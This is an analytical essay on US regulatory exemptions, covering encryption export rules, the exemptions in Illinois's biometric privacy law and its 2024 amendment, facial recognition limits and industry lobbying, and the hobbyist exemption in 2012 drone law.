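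Most of these pressures favoured selling to private buyers, but the exception for foreign governments had a separate cause. Under one of the September policy's three principles, officials would continue to review exports of strong encryption to foreign governments. Diffie and Landau describe national communication systems as the main target of US communications intelligence, which also explains why high-end network equipment could not qualify as retail. Industry comments influenced which organisations counted as governments, but the administration kept the restriction.

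### What privacy groups still wanted

The companies were mostly satisfied with the January rule, but privacy groups were not. The American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and EPIC argued that the government could still punish people for giving foreigners certain kinds of technical help with encryption. In a joint statement carried by EFF, they pointed out that software without encryption faced no such limit. The rule had lifted this restriction for help with public source code, so the objection applied mainly to other code and technology.

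Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, said that large companies could manage the review process but that an individual cryptographer might not. Diffie and Landau questioned whether the government could constitutionally require programmers to notify it before publishing code. The groups also wanted Congress to put the new freedoms into law, because a later administration could reverse a regulation. They lost the companies' help with this once SAFE stalled.

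### Government buyers in friendly countries

The restriction on government buyers soon became narrower. According to the preamble to the January rule, some companies feared that the European Union would let its own exporters sell encryption freely within Europe and to other specified countries. The Bureau promised that the administration would make sure US exporters were not at a disadvantage if this happened.

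In June 2000 the EU's Council of Ministers announced that change. On 17 July the Clinton administration removed the distinction between government and non-government buyers for 23 countries, including every EU member, and the regulations followed in October. A US company could now sell the custom network system to the French foreign ministry without a licence. The companies' request can be credited as a cause, because the Bureau had recorded it and promised to act, but Europe's decision determined when it acted. Sales to governments outside the 23 countries still needed the Bureau's approval unless the product counted as retail.

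## The Illinois biometric privacy law: private companies covered, banks and government contractors exempt

The US encryption rules were looser for private buyers than for government ones. By contrast, Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) controls how private companies handle fingerprints, face scans and similar data but does not bind state or local government. The first draft covered government too. Legislators have since introduced many bills to exempt more businesses, but the only major amendment to pass, in 2024, limited damages.

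### What the Act requires

The Act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and must get a written release. An employer may make signing the release a condition of the job. The company must publish a schedule for destroying the data within three years of its last contact with the person. It may not sell the data, and may share it only with consent, to complete a financial transaction the person requested, or where the law or a warrant requires it.

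Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus legal fees. No other state gave its residents such a right over biometric data, according to *Illinois Senate advances changes to state's biometric privacy law* (Meisel, 2024). Few people used it until about 2018. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that a person could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. By April 2024 people had filed about 2,000 lawsuits, and Facebook had paid $650 million to settle one of them.

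### How government dropped out of the bill

Senator Terry Link introduced the bill on 14 February 2008. As filed, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2400* (2008) applied to any "public agency or private entity" and set the same damages for both. It excused public agencies from the consent rules only for criminal investigations and prosecutions, or when they acted under a warrant or subpoena.

In March a Senate committee added agencies that issue driver's licences to the list of government exceptions. In April the full Senate added prisons, parole services, occupational licensing and background checks on public employees, and postponed all government coverage until 2011. On 28 May a House committee deleted every provision on public agencies (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status of SB 2400*, 2008).

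| Version in 2008 | Public agencies | Banks | Government contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 14 February | Covered, with exceptions for criminal cases and warrants | Covered | Covered |
| Passed by the Senate, 16 April | Covered from 2011, with many exceptions | Covered | Covered |
| House committee, 28 May | Not covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Passed by the House, 30 May, and enacted | Not covered | Exempt | Exempt |

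Instead of covering public agencies, the House created a committee to study their use of biometrics and report by January 2009. The governor did not sign the bill until 3 October 2008, and the section creating the committee expired on 1 January 2009. A bill to set up the committee again, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB0742* (2009), died that March. Other laws later restricted police use of face recognition.

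### The exemptions, and the thin record of who asked for them

The Act defines a "private entity" as any individual, company, association or other group, but not a government agency, court or judge. Section 25 exempts two kinds of private organisation. The Act does not apply "in any manner" to a financial institution, or its affiliate, that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. It also does not apply to contractors, subcontractors and agents of state or local government while they are working for that government, so a contractor may be exempt for one job and covered for the next.

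The Act also excludes some types of data. Its definition of a biometric identifier leaves out photographs, signatures, physical descriptions, donated organs, X-rays, and genetic material covered by another state law. It also leaves out information "captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information that organisations use for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A hospital is still a private entity under the Act, but some of the data it handles is exempt.

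The debates contain almost no evidence of who wanted these exclusions. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Transcript* (2008), Link said, "We have addressed all concerns of all parties," without naming any. Kathy Ryg, the House sponsor, described the amendment exempting contractors as a technical correction that also removed a clause on local government powers. She later listed the exemptions for hospitals, organ donation, fingerprint vendors, government subcontractors and banks, called them "necessary", and said she knew of no opposition, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Transcription Debate* (2008). Nobody asked a question, and the House passed the bill 113 to 0.

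House sponsors sometimes named the interests behind a bill. On the same day, the sponsor of an electronics recycling bill listed Apple, AT&T, Waste Management and the Sierra Club among its supporters. The best-documented outside role in BIPA is that of the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group that says it led the effort to pass the law. No trade association comes up in the debates. Without a dated request, none of the exemptions qualifies even as a match, the lowest grade of evidence.

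Other explanations are plausible but equally unproven. Banks could argue that federal law already regulated how they handled customers' data. The lengthening list of government exceptions suggests that agencies were objecting. The sponsors also had a reason to act quickly on private companies. Pay By Touch, which ran the largest fingerprint payment system in Illinois, had gone bankrupt, and Ryg told the House that a court had approved the sale of its database. The findings in Link's first draft named Pay By Touch and listed banks among the places testing it, but the enacted findings mention neither.

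### How courts read the exemptions

Once the lawsuits began, defendants had good reason to test the exemptions, and judges often read them broadly. Argentine and Yovanic (2024), two lawyers who defend companies in these cases, review the main rulings in *Privacy In Focus*.

The leading decision on contractors is *Enriquez v. Navy Pier* (2022), a case against the company that runs the tourist attraction on Chicago's lakefront. A state appeals court held that a business is exempt if it is a contractor, its client is a unit of government, and it was working for that unit when it collected or shared the data. Trial courts have since disagreed about how closely to examine the third condition. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, one court asked only whether the employee had worked for the company while it held a government contract, while others said they might need evidence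 about the type of contract or its share of the company's revenue.

Suppose a cleaning company has one small city contract and hundreds of private clients, and all its staff clock in by fingerprint. If the exemption depends only on whether the company held the city contract when it collected the fingerprints, it could block even claims by staff who never cleaned a city building. If revenue from the contract also matters, the company probably would not be exempt, and it would have to go through costly evidence-gathering before it found out.

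The health care exclusion reached the Illinois Supreme Court in *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital*. Nurses had sued over the biometric checks they had to pass to get medication from a cabinet. The lower courts ruled that the exclusion applied only to patients' data. In November 2023 the Supreme Court reversed them, because the word "or" in the exclusion separates two categories: information captured from a patient, and information used for treatment, payment or operations, whoever it comes from. The court added that health workers' data was not always exempt. According to Chambers, one of the main open questions in 2025 was still whether the exclusion extends to the time clocks that hospital staff use.

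Federal trial judges went further in two 2022 cases. One judge counted a shopper as a patient because she had used a website to see how glasses would look on her face, although she had not consulted an eye doctor or bought anything. In the other case, DePaul University defeated a claim over exam-monitoring software by arguing that its part in the federal student aid programme made it a financial institution. Probably no one who voted on the law in 2008 expected the bank exemption to cover a university's exams.

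The Act does not exempt unionised employers, but the Illinois Supreme Court gave them some protection in *Walton v. Roosevelt University* (2023). It held that federal labour law overrides BIPA claims by workers whose union contract gives management broad rights. Those workers must use the contract's procedures, which may mean individual arbitration instead of a class action.

### Bills to exempt more businesses

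Facebook, rather than a trade association, was behind an early attempt to weaken the Act, according to a report in The Verge reproduced in *Biometrics bill faces tough hurdles* (Miller, 2018). The 2018 amendment could have given the company much more freedom to use face recognition in Illinois, but it did not become law.

By 2021 the proposals had multiplied. Glonina (2021), in *BIPA Legislation Introduced in 2021*, listed eleven bills, two of which would have repealed the Act. All eleven stalled that year. These are the main groups that bills from 2021 onwards would have exempted:

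| Who would have left | Bill |
|---|---|
| Employers using scans for working hours, security, building access or personnel matters | SB 1607 (2021) |
| Temporary staffing agencies | HB 3112 (2021) |
| "Licensed operators" of a facility that collects biometric data | HB 3414 (2021) |
| Companies whose union contracts set their own biometric policies | HB 559 (2021) |
| Businesses with five or fewer employees | SB 3319 (2024) |
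| Internet dating services, when they use the data for security | HB 5836 |

The small-employer bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3319* (2024), would have added only a few words to the definition of "private entity". The ACLU of Illinois objected in its *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* that a single person can collect someone's biometric data without permission. The bill never left the committee that assigns bills.

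Other bills would have narrowed the definition of the technology instead. A fingerprint clock can convert a scan into a string of numbers that nobody can turn back into a fingerprint. SB 300, a 2021 bill, would have excluded such data, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois state lawmakers consider biometric data privacy law overhaul*. Many employers could have fallen outside the Act under that wording, even though it did not mention employers.

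The most persistent proposal was an exception for "security purposes". Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, sponsored versions in 2021 and 2023. The later version, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1511* (2023), defined these purposes to include preventing retail theft, controlling access to property and assisting police investigations. Such an exception would let a shop scan customers' faces for known shoplifters without asking their permission.

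Even businesses that already had an exemption could find it useless. *Fingerprint vendors, locksmiths say their BIPA exemption doesn't actually exempt them* (Miller, 2023) describes a message that Miller received in May 2023 from an unnamed correspondent, written on behalf of small vendors that take fingerprints for background checks. Under the Act, nothing in it should be read to "conflict with" the state law that licenses fingerprint vendors, locksmiths and private detectives. The correspondent called this circular, because the licensing rules require vendors to follow BIPA. A vendor that did everything right could still be sued and have to pay for its defense.

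The vendors' clause was weaker than the one for banks. Section 25 exempts banks from the Act, but for vendors it only rules out a conflict between two laws, and a vendor can usually obey both. The correspondent proposed amending the licensing law, rather than strengthening the BIPA exemption, so that complaints would go to the state licensing department or lead to a court order instead of damages.

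### The White Castle ruling and the 2024 amendment

Two rulings in early 2023 greatly increased what companies could owe. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, the Illinois Supreme Court gave people five years to sue, rather than the one year that business groups wanted. Two weeks later, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, the court ruled 4–3 that a new claim arises each time a company scans a fingerprint without proper consent.

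White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that a class of up to 9,500 current and former workers could claim more than $17 billion. At $1,000 a violation, that is about 1,800 scans per worker, or a few years of scanning a finger several times a shift. The court noted that damages were discretionary and that nothing in the Act suggested lawmakers wanted to destroy a business. It asked the legislature to "make clear its intent" on damages.

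In May 2023, Senate Democrats proposed an amendment to a House bill, HB 3811, that would count repeated scans of the same person by the same method as one violation but raise the payment for each violation by half. Nine business groups jointly opposed it, including the state's chamber of commerce, the technology association TechNet, and groups representing manufacturers, retailers, hotels and railroads. Miller (2023) published their demands in *Dems' BIPA change assailed by business groups*. They included proof of harm, time to correct violations, a one-year limit on lawsuits, simpler consent and an exception for security. Of these, only the security exception would have exempted any use of biometrics from the consent rules.

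The proposal failed. Senate President Don Harmon complained that association leaders had "punched us in the nose" over an offer he considered very friendly to business, according to Capitol Fax's *The bitter and puzzling BIPA fight* (2023).

Cunningham returned in 2024 with SB 2979. It kept the 2023 rule of one recovery per person but left out the higher payments. It also let companies obtain consent by electronic signature, another of the coalition's requests. The Senate passed it 46 to 13 in April, the House passed it 81 to 30 in May, and it took effect on 2 August. The current statute, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defines "private entity" as it did in 2008.

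For White Castle's 9,500 workers, the new rule would reduce the maximum for unlawful collection to $9.5 million if the company was negligent, or $47.5 million if it was reckless. Unlawful sharing of the data could add more. The amount a company owes now depends mainly on how many people it scans, not how often. A shop with four workers would owe $4,000 for negligent collection, plus legal fees. This gives small employers some of the relief they would have received from the exemption in SB 3319.

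Some business groups fully supported the bill, but a coalition of industry groups said it did not go far enough, mainly because it would not help companies that already faced lawsuits. The National Federation of Independent Business, which had opposed the 2023 proposal, called the changes "important reforms" in *Illinois Senate Passes BIPA Changes* (2024) but regretted that they were not retroactive. Senate Republican leader John Curran said he wished the bill did more but sided with the groups that supported it.

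Cunningham credited the court and called the bill a response to its invitation. The associations' clearest success was the removal of the 50 percent increase in payments, which they had publicly opposed a year earlier. Cunningham did not say why he dropped the increase, so this is only a match between their position and the outcome. Ferrero (2025), in a law review comment, links the legislature's change of course to the two 2023 rulings and the wave of employee lawsuits.

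### Why damages were easier to change than coverage

The associations sought exemptions and limits on lawsuits at the same time, and several of the 2021 bills combined the two. But only the limits on lawsuits helped every member of the coalition, which ranged from hotels to railroads. An exemption for staffing agencies, for example, would not have helped a trucking company that used the same kind of fingerprint clock.

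Opponents could also answer any exemption by pointing out that a stolen fingerprint does the same damage whoever collected it. A limit on damages left every company with the same duties, so its supporters could present it as a correction to an extreme result. The court's opinion supported that argument, because the court had asked lawmakers to reconsider damages but had not suggested that the Act covered too many businesses.

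Some proposals would have exempted no one but made the Act hard to enforce. Edits in a marked-up copy of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), hosted by an association of senior-care providers, would have given employers 30 days to correct mistakes before a worker could sue. A margin note pointed out that the Act requires consent "first", before collection, so an employer that had skipped this step could never correct it. The note suggested deleting "first".

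### Data centres and the 2025 proposals

Data centre operators complained that SB 2979, the 2024 amendment, did not protect them when they stored biometric data for clients that might have broken the law. After the amendment, the technology association Chamber of Progress asked lawmakers to exempt data centres from the notice and consent rules, according to an article carried by the radio station Cities 92.9. It argued that data centres collect nothing themselves and only supply infrastructure to companies that do. Kouri Marshall, one of its regional directors, said that companies building AI infrastructure saw Illinois as "a legal minefield".

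The Act's wording partly supports this distinction. Companies that "collect" or "otherwise obtain" biometric data must get consent, while any company "in possession" of the data must protect it and publish a schedule for destroying it. An express exemption would settle whether storing a client's data counts as obtaining it. Labour unions whose members would build the data centres reportedly supported the campaign, which gave Chamber of Progress an ally with influence among Democrats.

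A broader bill in the 2025–2026 session, published by the Illinois General Assembly, combined many of the earlier ideas. It included the security exception and would have exempted federal contractors, companies whose union contracts set their own biometric policies, and time clocks and locks that store only a numerical version of a scan. It would also have excluded from the definition of "person" anyone with whom a company had no knowing contact, which could have removed protection from people whose faces a company had copied from the internet. HB 2838, whose official summary describes the same main changes, went back to the House Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2838*.

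## Facial recognition: limits on public agencies, few on business

BIPA covers private companies in Illinois but not public agencies. Most of the limits that US cities and states have placed on facial recognition since 2019 apply to police and other public agencies, while shops, landlords and concert venues in most places can still scan faces. The Security Industry Association (SIA), whose members make and install these systems, opposed the limits on agencies, though it sometimes asked for exemptions instead.

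Facial recognition software turns a face into a numerical pattern and compares it with stored patterns. Five rules and bills show how differently legislators chose the users to bind:

| Rule or bill | Public agencies | Private users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal commercial bill, March 2019 | Exempt | Covered, but free to skip consent for "security applications" | Died in committee |
| San Francisco, May 2019 | City departments covered | Not covered | Enacted |
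| Washington State, March 2020 | State and local agencies covered | Not covered | Enacted |
| Federal moratorium bill, June 2020 | Federal agencies covered, with limits on states too | Not covered | Died in committee |
| Portland, Oregon, September 2020 | City bureaus covered | Covered in places open to the public | Enacted |

### San Francisco and Portland

San Francisco's ordinance bars city departments from obtaining, keeping or using facial recognition technology, or any information that comes from it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). The ban on using such information appears to rule out using a match found by another police force. The ordinance does not cover private companies.

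Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the ordinance to the police's false arrest of Denise Green, which led the city to re-examine its policy. Campaigners also described the danger as government surveillance. When the city's supervisors passed the ban by 8 votes to 1, EFF celebrated the end of "government use" and warned that the technology could soon track people in real time. MIT Technology Review called regulating companies "a thornier problem" and suggested that the ordinance might be a first step.

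Portland went further. One ordinance immediately barred city bureaus from using the technology. Another, which took effect in January 2021, banned private entities from using it in places of public accommodation, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. Portland was the first US jurisdiction to do this, according to Hunton's *Portland, Oregon Becomes First Jurisdiction in U.S. to Ban the Commercial Use* (2020). The City of Portland's code chapter, *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, has three exceptions: complying with the law, unlocking one's own or an employer's device, and automatic face detection in social media apps. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater.

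Portland's coverage depends on the place as well as the user. The ban applies to a hotel that scans guests in its lobby. It probably does not apply to a company that scans staff at a private entrance, because the definition of covered places excludes any that is "in its nature distinctly private". That wording and an exclusion for private residences probably also exempt a landlord who scans tenants at the door of an apartment block. Neither ordinance covers state or federal agencies.

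Amazon, the Security Industry Association (SIA), the International Biometrics + Identity Association and a technology think tank opposed Portland's ban on private use of facial recognition, according to ITIF's *Portland's Facial Recognition Ban* (2020). SIA (2020) called the city's decisions shortsighted and argued that companies would find it harder to protect their property, staff and customers. The council unanimously passed both the private ban and a separate ordinance covering city agencies.

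### SIA and the federal moratorium bill

SIA had more than 1,100 member businesses in 2020, and Bloomberg Government's *Facial Recognition Tech Finds Public Support in Industry Survey* names NEC, Clearview AI and IDEMIA among the companies SIA represents. A ban on use applies to the buyers of a system, not its maker, so SIA was mostly defending its members' customers.

In October 2019 the Security Industry Association (SIA) wrote to Congress with the US Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice, two airport associations and others to oppose bans on public-sector use of facial recognition. SIA also resisted separate rules for business. In January 2020 Jake Parker, its senior director of government relations, told a House committee that SIA did not support moratoriums or blanket bans. He added that regulating commercial use "only makes sense in the context of a national data privacy policy" (Parker, 2020,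 *Statement of Jake Parker*). Congress had not passed such a policy.

On 25 June 2020 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have stopped federal agencies from acquiring or using a "biometric surveillance system" unless Congress passed a law authorising that use. The *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020) defines the term as any software that performs "facial recognition or other remote biometric recognition". The definition covers software based on what it does, not why an agency uses it, so a camera that checks a traveller against a passport photo would count, as would one that scans a crowd.

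The next day the Security Industry Association (2020) objected that the bill would ban most federal use of "nearly all biometric and related image analytics technologies" and label them all surveillance "regardless of application". The objection that the bill ignored application was fair, but the claim about nearly all biometrics went beyond the text, because the word "remote" seems to exclude touch-based fingerprint readers. SIA proposed no replacement definition but said it would support a law on transparency, procedures and oversight.

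The bill died in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB4084*. When Markey reintroduced it in June 2021, the Security Industry Association (2021) opposed it again and noted that the two versions were largely alike. Its objection to the definition had apparently not persuaded the sponsors.

### Verifying a person and identifying one

The Security Industry Association (SIA) wanted lawmakers to distinguish between two uses of facial recognition. *SIA Principles for the Responsible and Effective Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) defines verification as checking that a person is who they claim to be. A phone does this when it compares its owner's face with the stored one. Identification means searching a database for a match to an unknown face, as detectives do when they compare a security camera image with mugshots. SIA also argued that detecting or counting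 faces, without working out whose they are, should not qualify as facial recognition.

A ban limited to identification would still stop the mugshot search, but it would not stop an agency from checking a traveller's face against a passport or a benefit claimant's against a driving licence. The agency would remain covered, but for fewer of its activities, much as CALEA covers a phone company's calls but not its email.

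Face-recognition door locks can fall on either side of this distinction. Some read a staff card and compare the holder's face with one photo. Locks that work without a card have to search the whole staff list, as in a mugshot search but on a smaller scale. An exemption for one-to-one matching would therefore cover only some access systems, so a seller of door locks would benefit more from an exemption for a specific use, such as building access.

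SIA asked for an exemption of that kind in Massachusetts, where the state Senate had passed a police reform bill that would have banned almost all use of facial recognition by any government body in the state, including public hospitals. The bill already exempted personal devices. In the Security Industry Association's *S. 2820 testimony opposing Section 65 ban on use of facial recognition* (2020), sent to two House committee chairs in July, Parker asked legislators to exempt building systems too, arguing that unlocking a door is like unlocking a phone. He also asked them to replace the ban with limits on specific uses.

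Massachusetts eventually set conditions that apply only to law enforcement, so public hospitals and offices got more than the exception for doors. This outcome matches Parker's request, but the available evidence does not show that the request led to it.

In February 2021, the Minneapolis city council banned city agencies from using facial recognition, with an exception for access control and security in workplaces. The Security Industry Association (SIA) testified on 10 February, two days before the vote, but its testimony probably did not produce the exception. According to the association's *SIA Weighs In on Biometrics and Facial Recognition Legislation* (2021), the exception was already in the ordinance the council was considering.

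Portland's code defines face recognition as a one-to-many search, which suggests that a shop could still check a customer's face against a single photo. But the code also exempts verification on personal devices, which would be unnecessary if the ban already excluded every one-to-one check.

### The count of 17 states

In July 2021 SIA announced that bills to ban or heavily restrict facial recognition had failed in at least 17 states during the 2020 and 2021 sessions. Nearly all the bills would have restricted use by state and local government but not private use. The trade magazine SDM published the announcement as *Most State Legislatures Have Rejected Bans and Severe Restrictions on Facial Recognition* (2021).

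The 17 states in SIA's own count are a minority of the 50, as Biometric Update's *Some states reject facial recognition for police, but a groundswell may be* (2021) pointed out. SIA also counted a state if one bill failed there, even if the legislature passed a milder one. Maine, Massachusetts and Washington are on the list, although the same announcement describes the limits on government use that all three enacted.

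The count also doesn't measure SIA's influence, because its best examples are of public agencies defending themselves. A Colorado House committee rejected a ban by 12 votes to 0 after the state's labour and justice departments, sheriffs and police chiefs testified. Montana's justice department raised similar concerns before the state House voted down a bill. In Hawaii, where SIA did testify, a bill failed in committee, but the city of Honolulu had also warned that a ban would cut its police off from federal and other states' databases. Agencies that face a ban can tell legislators directly which services they would lose, so they may need an association less than a chain of shops does.

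SIA's opponents won in some states. Vermont and Virginia banned police use of facial recognition, although Vermont's legislature voted within months to exempt software for investigating child sexual exploitation. Utah set detailed conditions on agencies' use, with the support of both its public safety department and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Among the 18 localities that SIA counted as moving against the technology, only Portland and Baltimore also restricted private use. Baltimore's measure did not cover access control and security systems.

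### Washington State: a law that Microsoft wanted and SIA opposed

Washington's law, SB 6280, requires state and local agencies to publish a report on any facial recognition service before they use it. Agencies also need a warrant or court order for real-time identification or continuing surveillance, except in emergencies.

Microsoft was the main corporate supporter of Washington's facial recognition law. At the first House committee hearing, only the sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, and Microsoft's representative spoke in favour, according to the legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). The ACLU of Washington, which wanted a moratorium, wrote that Microsoft had strongly supported the first version. Microsoft's president, praising the law in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, mentioned that Nguyen worked for the company when the legislature was not in session. This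 shows support and unusually close access, but not that Microsoft wrote the definitions.

SIA opposed the bill at the same hearing, as did the ACLU and the state's sheriffs and police chiefs, each for different reasons. The official summary does not say who made each argument, but two sound like industry arguments, and Parker was the only industry witness among the opponents. One was a request to exempt one-to-one verification of people who opt in. The other was about a requirement that sellers open their software to independent testing. Because small developers who built systems for government did not offer them publicly, the witness wanted testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to count instead.

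The enacted text, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), includes neither change. The definition still covers verification, and the testing duty has no federal alternative. Microsoft praised that duty, so the sellers were divided over it. De Figueiredo and Tiller's account of lobbying suggests that a large firm would act alone in that situation.

The final text exempts agencies that work with a federal agency to verify travellers at airports and seaports, an exemption that was not in the version the House passed on 6 March. The Port of Seattle had testified in another House committee and had a direct interest, so it is at least as likely as SIA to have been the source.

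The House version would also have covered private companies. A shop would have needed a customer's consent before adding their face to its system, and people could have sued for at least $7,500 per violation. The Senate rejected the House's changes. After negotiations, both chambers passed a version on 12 March that bound only state and local agencies.

A separate privacy bill, SB 6281, would have required companies to get consent too, except for some security or safety purposes. Both chambers had voted for some coverage of business, but the bill failed because they disagreed on enforcement, according to *Recapping Washington State's Privacy and Facial Recognition Bills* (2020). The House wanted to let individuals sue, while the Senate wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law.

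### The exemption for "security applications"

In March 2019, Senators Roy Blunt and Brian Schatz proposed a federal bill, the Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act, that would require companies to get consent before using facial recognition to identify or track consumers. The bill covered private companies but missed one of their main uses of the technology, and it excluded every level of government. Microsoft and other technology companies supported it, according to Proskauer's *Bipartisan Facial Recognition Privacy Bill Introduced in Congress* (2019).

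Companies would not have needed consent, or even to give notice, for a "security application", which the U.S. Senate text defines as "loss prevention and any other application intended to detect or prevent criminal activity". Winston & Strawn's *Proposed Federal Law Broadens Regulatory Landscape for Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) explains that this includes shoplifting and fraud. A supermarket could have scanned every customer for known shoplifters without telling them, but it would have needed their consent to use the same cameras to recognise regular customers and send them offers. The exemption resembles the one Senator Cunningham later proposed for BIPA.

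The exemption was in the bill as introduced, so any influence on it came earlier. Executives from FaceFirst, a facial recognition company, briefed Blunt's office, and Identity Week's *FaceFirst partnering with lawmakers on facial recognition regulations* describes the trip as an effort to help an existing bill move forward. This is evidence that FaceFirst supported the text, but not that its requests shaped it. The exemption does not meet even the standard for a match, and the bill died in committee.

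### Why government was the target

Shops and landlords escaped limits mainly because few bills covered them. By SIA's own account, nearly all the failed state bills left private use alone. Trade associations may have protected private users because those users buy from their members, but that motive does not explain why private users fared better than police forces. SIA defended the police most often, yet most of the limits apply to them. Legislators may have left business out to avoid a fight with associations, the kind of hidden influence that Dür describes, but Portland's unanimous vote suggests that a determined council did not fear one.

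Civil liberties groups' choice of target explains more. San Francisco's campaign began with a police stop, and EPIC's *Bill to Ban Face Surveillance Introduced in Congress* (2020) presented the moratorium bill as a way to stop government use. The ACLU of Washington asked for a pause so that affected communities, rather than vendors or police, could decide whether agencies should use the technology. Government was also the simpler target because a council can order its own departments to stop, whereas Portland had to define public places, list exceptions and create a right to sue before it could regulate shops.

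When a proposal did cover business, the debate shifted to its terms. Opponents of letting people sue under Washington's privacy bill argued that such lawsuits would be frivolous and hurt innovation, and the bill failed over whether to allow them.

### From 2024 to 2026

Some campaigners have since sought limits on private use. A coalition that includes EPIC has urged New York's legislature to pass four bills limiting biometric recognition by police and in housing, schools and places open to the public. Two of the bills would apply to landlords and venues, which most earlier bans did not cover.

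Industry groups have kept defending government buyers, mainly by describing their use of facial recognition as verification. In April 2024, SIA and IBIA asked congressional leaders to keep a ban on facial recognition by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) out of an aviation bill, according to Security Today's *SIA, IBIA Oppose Adding Extraneous Prohibitions on TSA Use of Facial Biometrics* (2024). Their letter called the system, then in use at more than 80 airports, "traveler verification". The groups also said that the TSA did not keep the data after each check, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *SIA, IBIA oppose prohibitions on TSA use of facial biometrics*.

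California's ban on real-time facial recognition with police body cameras expired in January 2023. A later bill, AB 1814, would only have stopped police from arresting someone solely on the basis of a one-to-many match, according to Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading*. SIA had accepted the same limit in its 2020 principles. Critics of the bill, including men whom police had wrongly arrested after a match, wanted a wider ban.

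In January 2026, Portland's city code still banned private use of facial recognition, with exceptions for legal compliance, personal devices and social media.

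## Model aircraft and hobby drones: an exemption won in 2012 and lost in 2018

US drone law treated people who fly for fun differently from people who fly for business, even when both owned the same model of drone, whereas most facial recognition rules separate government users from private ones. In 2012 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, from making new rules for hobbyists who met certain conditions. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), a membership body for people who build and fly model aircraft, had campaigned for this exemption. Companies that wanted to fly drones commercially later asked Congress to repeal it, and Congress did so in 2018.

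### How the AMA got its exemption

For decades the FAA did not regulate model aircraft. In 1981 it published voluntary guidelines, such as staying below 400 feet. In 2007 it announced mandatory rules for businesses that flew unmanned aircraft but kept its guidelines for hobbyists voluntary. By early 2011 it was drafting a rule for all small unmanned aircraft, and the AMA wanted its members' planes left out.

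On 15 February 2011 Senator James Inhofe filed an amendment to the Senate's FAA bill. It barred the FAA from regulating model aircraft flown for recreation, sport, competition or academic purposes if the flyer followed the safety guidelines of a "nationwide community-based organization" (Congressional Record 2011). The Senate passed the bill with this exemption. In the press release *AMA Works to Amend Reauthorization Bill*, the president of the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) thanked Inhofe on behalf of 140,000 members. The House bill had no such provision, and in *Keep Those Letters Coming* the AMA's lobbyist, Hanson (2011), urged members to write to Congress for one.

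The negotiators who merged the two bills kept the Senate's exemption but narrowed it. According to their explanatory statement (U.S. Congress, 2012), they replaced sport, competition and academic purposes with "hobby". They also added duties to give way to manned aircraft and to notify nearby airports, and they preserved the FAA's power to act against dangerous flying. The president signed the law on 14 February 2012.

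### Section 336

Section 336 of the 2012 law defined a model aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that is capable of sustained flight, stays within the operator's sight, and flies for hobby or recreation. The FAA could not make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met five conditions:

1. The operator flies it strictly for hobby or recreational use.
2. The operator follows a community-based set of safety guidelines and flies within the programming of a nationwide community-based organisation.
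3. It weighs no more than 55 pounds, unless it has passed a design, inspection and flight-testing programme that a community-based organisation runs.
4. It does not interfere with manned aircraft and gives way to them.
5. Within five miles of an airport, the operator notifies the airport and its control tower before flying.

Section 336 exempted model aircraft and also took away the regulator's power to cover them later, so only Congress could change who was covered. Most carve-outs only remove a group from one rule.

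The section did not name the AMA, but the negotiators described the kind of organisation they meant. It would have members, represent the country's aeromodellers, issue comprehensive safety guidelines, work with schools and other aviation associations, and speak for its members to government. The AMA fitted the whole description, and the FAA later used it as an example. The law therefore exempted the AMA's members and let other hobbyists qualify by following its safety code. The FAA expected flyers to follow such an organisation's guidelines but did not say they had to join it.

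The evidence that the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) brought about the 2012 exemption is strong, though most of it comes from the AMA. In February 2012 the AMA described Inhofe as the champion of its efforts, and in another post it credited tens of thousands of members who had written, telephoned or donated. By 2016 it was calling section 336 "the AMA amendment" (*Special Rule for Model Aircraft Remains Intact*, 2016). The AMA had reason to tell its members such things, but the negotiators' description of a qualifying organisation supports its account. This is a credited change. The request was probably easy to grant, because the FAA already left hobbyists alone.

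The AMA lost the explicit protection for academic flying, and Hanson (2012), in *Congress Acts to Protect Aeromodeling*, warned members that the FAA could still pursue anyone who endangered other aircraft.

### The dispute over what counted as a hobby

In June 2014 the FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014) excluded flights connected to a business from the definition of hobby flying, even if nobody paid for them. Someone could use a model aircraft to check whether vegetables grown for pleasure needed water, but a farmer could not do the same over a commercial crop. An estate agent could not photograph a house for a listing. A seller who offered free delivery by drone was also flying for business, because the delivery helped to sell the goods.

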